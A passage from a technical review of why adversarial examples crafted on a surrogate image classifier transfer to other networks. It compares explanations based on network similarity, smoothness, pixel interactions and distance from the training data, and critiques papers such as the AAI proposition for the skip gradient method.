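High similarity isn't enough for good transfer either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained a VGG-16 target with Mixup and attacked it from two ResNet-18 surrogates, one trained normally and one with Mixup. The Mixup surrogate was more similar to the target (0.160 versus 0.038) but fooled it less often (54.4% versus 69.3%). Mixup usually made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which may be why the closer match didn't help. None of these studies raised similarity while holding smoothness fixed, so the effect of similarity itself is less certain than its high correlation with transfer suggests.

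The study doesn't cover methods that alter a trained surrogate during the attack, such as ghost networks, the skip gradient method, LinBP and the Backward Propagation Attack. For LinBP, one could compare the vector the attack uses with the target's true gradient. Smoothness is harder to define, because that vector may not be the gradient of any function.

### Interactions between pixels

The game-theoretic explanation, introduced with the skip gradient method, attributes transfer to weak interactions between the changes to different pixels. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* divides the perturbation into a 16×16 grid and treats each region as a player. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is how much more $a$ adds to the loss when $b$ is present, averaged over sets $S$ of other regions that are already perturbed:

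$$v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\}) + v(S)$$

The paper argues that attacks with many steps produce stronger interactions than one-step attacks and transfer worse. Its explanation is that an attack tends to push an image towards the class that the surrogate ranks second, but the target may rank a different class second. Interactions that depend on many other regions are the largest and transfer least.

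This explanation is closely related to smoothness. If $a$ and $b$ are single pixels with small changes $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, the expression above is approximately

$$\delta_a \, \delta_b \, \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_a \, \partial x_b}$$

The interaction is thus one entry of the matrix of second derivatives, multiplied by the two changes, so a smooth surrogate can have only weak interactions.

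The twelve methods include ghost networks, LinBP, the intrinsic adversarial attack and adversarially trained surrogates, as well as momentum and other methods that don't alter the surrogate. The earlier version of the theory covered the skip gradient method. Neither the twelve nor the earlier version includes the Backward Propagation Attack, path search, LGV, the Bayesian surrogate or dark surrogates, some of which came later. None of the twelve is specific to transformers.

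The strongest evidence for the interaction theory is still the attack that penalises interactions directly. Removing parts of existing methods that sometimes increased interactions also improved transfer. But the theory describes how the surrogate responds to a perturbation and has no term for the target, so it can't explain why ConViT-B is much harder to fool than VGG-16 when the surrogate is ResNet-50 but not when it is ViT-B. It also explains why some adversarial training improves transfer but not why too much reduces it, since the most robust surrogates are also very smooth.

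### Moving images away from the training data

Another explanation is that classifiers trained on the same images should all do badly on images unlike their training data, so a perturbation that makes an image untypical of its class should fool many networks. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, also apply this to targeted attacks, by moving the image towards typical examples of the target class.

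AAI, short for alignment between the adversarial attack and the intrinsic attack, measures this for a given surrogate:

$$\mathrm{AAI} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x|y}\left[-\frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2} \cdot \nabla_x \log p(x|y)\right]$$

Here $p(x|y)$ is the probability density of images in class $y$. Its gradient points towards more typical images, so AAI is large when raising the surrogate's loss makes the image less typical. Wang, Mo and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their interpretation requires it. The true density is unknown, but an equivalent formula uses only the surrogate's gradients.

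AAI was introduced with the intrinsic adversarial attack. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the attack reduces the influence of the deeper layers, which lets it reach low-density regions where many transferable images lie. This explanation applies to the attack's two changes, softplus activations and weakened residual modules, which other methods also use.

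Wang, Mo and colleagues use AAI to explain the skip gradient method. Their Proposition 1 concerns a network $\hat{y} = x + g(x)$ with two inputs, two outputs and one residual block $g$. It uses a hinge loss, which is linear until the score passes a threshold and zero afterwards. It also requires that

$$\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert_F \le 1, \qquad 0 \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

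everywhere in the data. Under these conditions, some decay factor γ between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as the ordinary gradient's.

The proposition doesn't identify that γ or show that the values attackers use, such as 0.2 or 0.6, raise AAI. It also doesn't extend to a second block or to more inputs. Even the toy block from the first section breaks the first condition, since the derivative of its residual module has a norm of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Wang, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition explains their method only in one specific setting. They rely on the earlier work for the claim that higher AAI causes better transfer, which the proposition doesn't show.

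Distribution-relevant fine-tuning, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues propose, provides the best practical evidence for the data-distribution explanation, but its results were mixed across the 2026 benchmark and TA-Bench. The other methods in the benchmarks, including LGV and ghost networks, were not designed around the data distribution, and the explanation does not specifically account for them.

Like interaction strength, AAI doesn't depend on the target, so it can't explain why similarity between networks matters. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) accounts for the target by treating adversarial images as samples that are both close to the original and likely under a distribution defined by the attacked classifier. An image that satisfies both conditions for one classifier may be very unlikely under another classifier's distribution, in which case it doesn't transfer. The paper illustrates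 this with a diagram but doesn't measure how much these distributions overlap for real networks.
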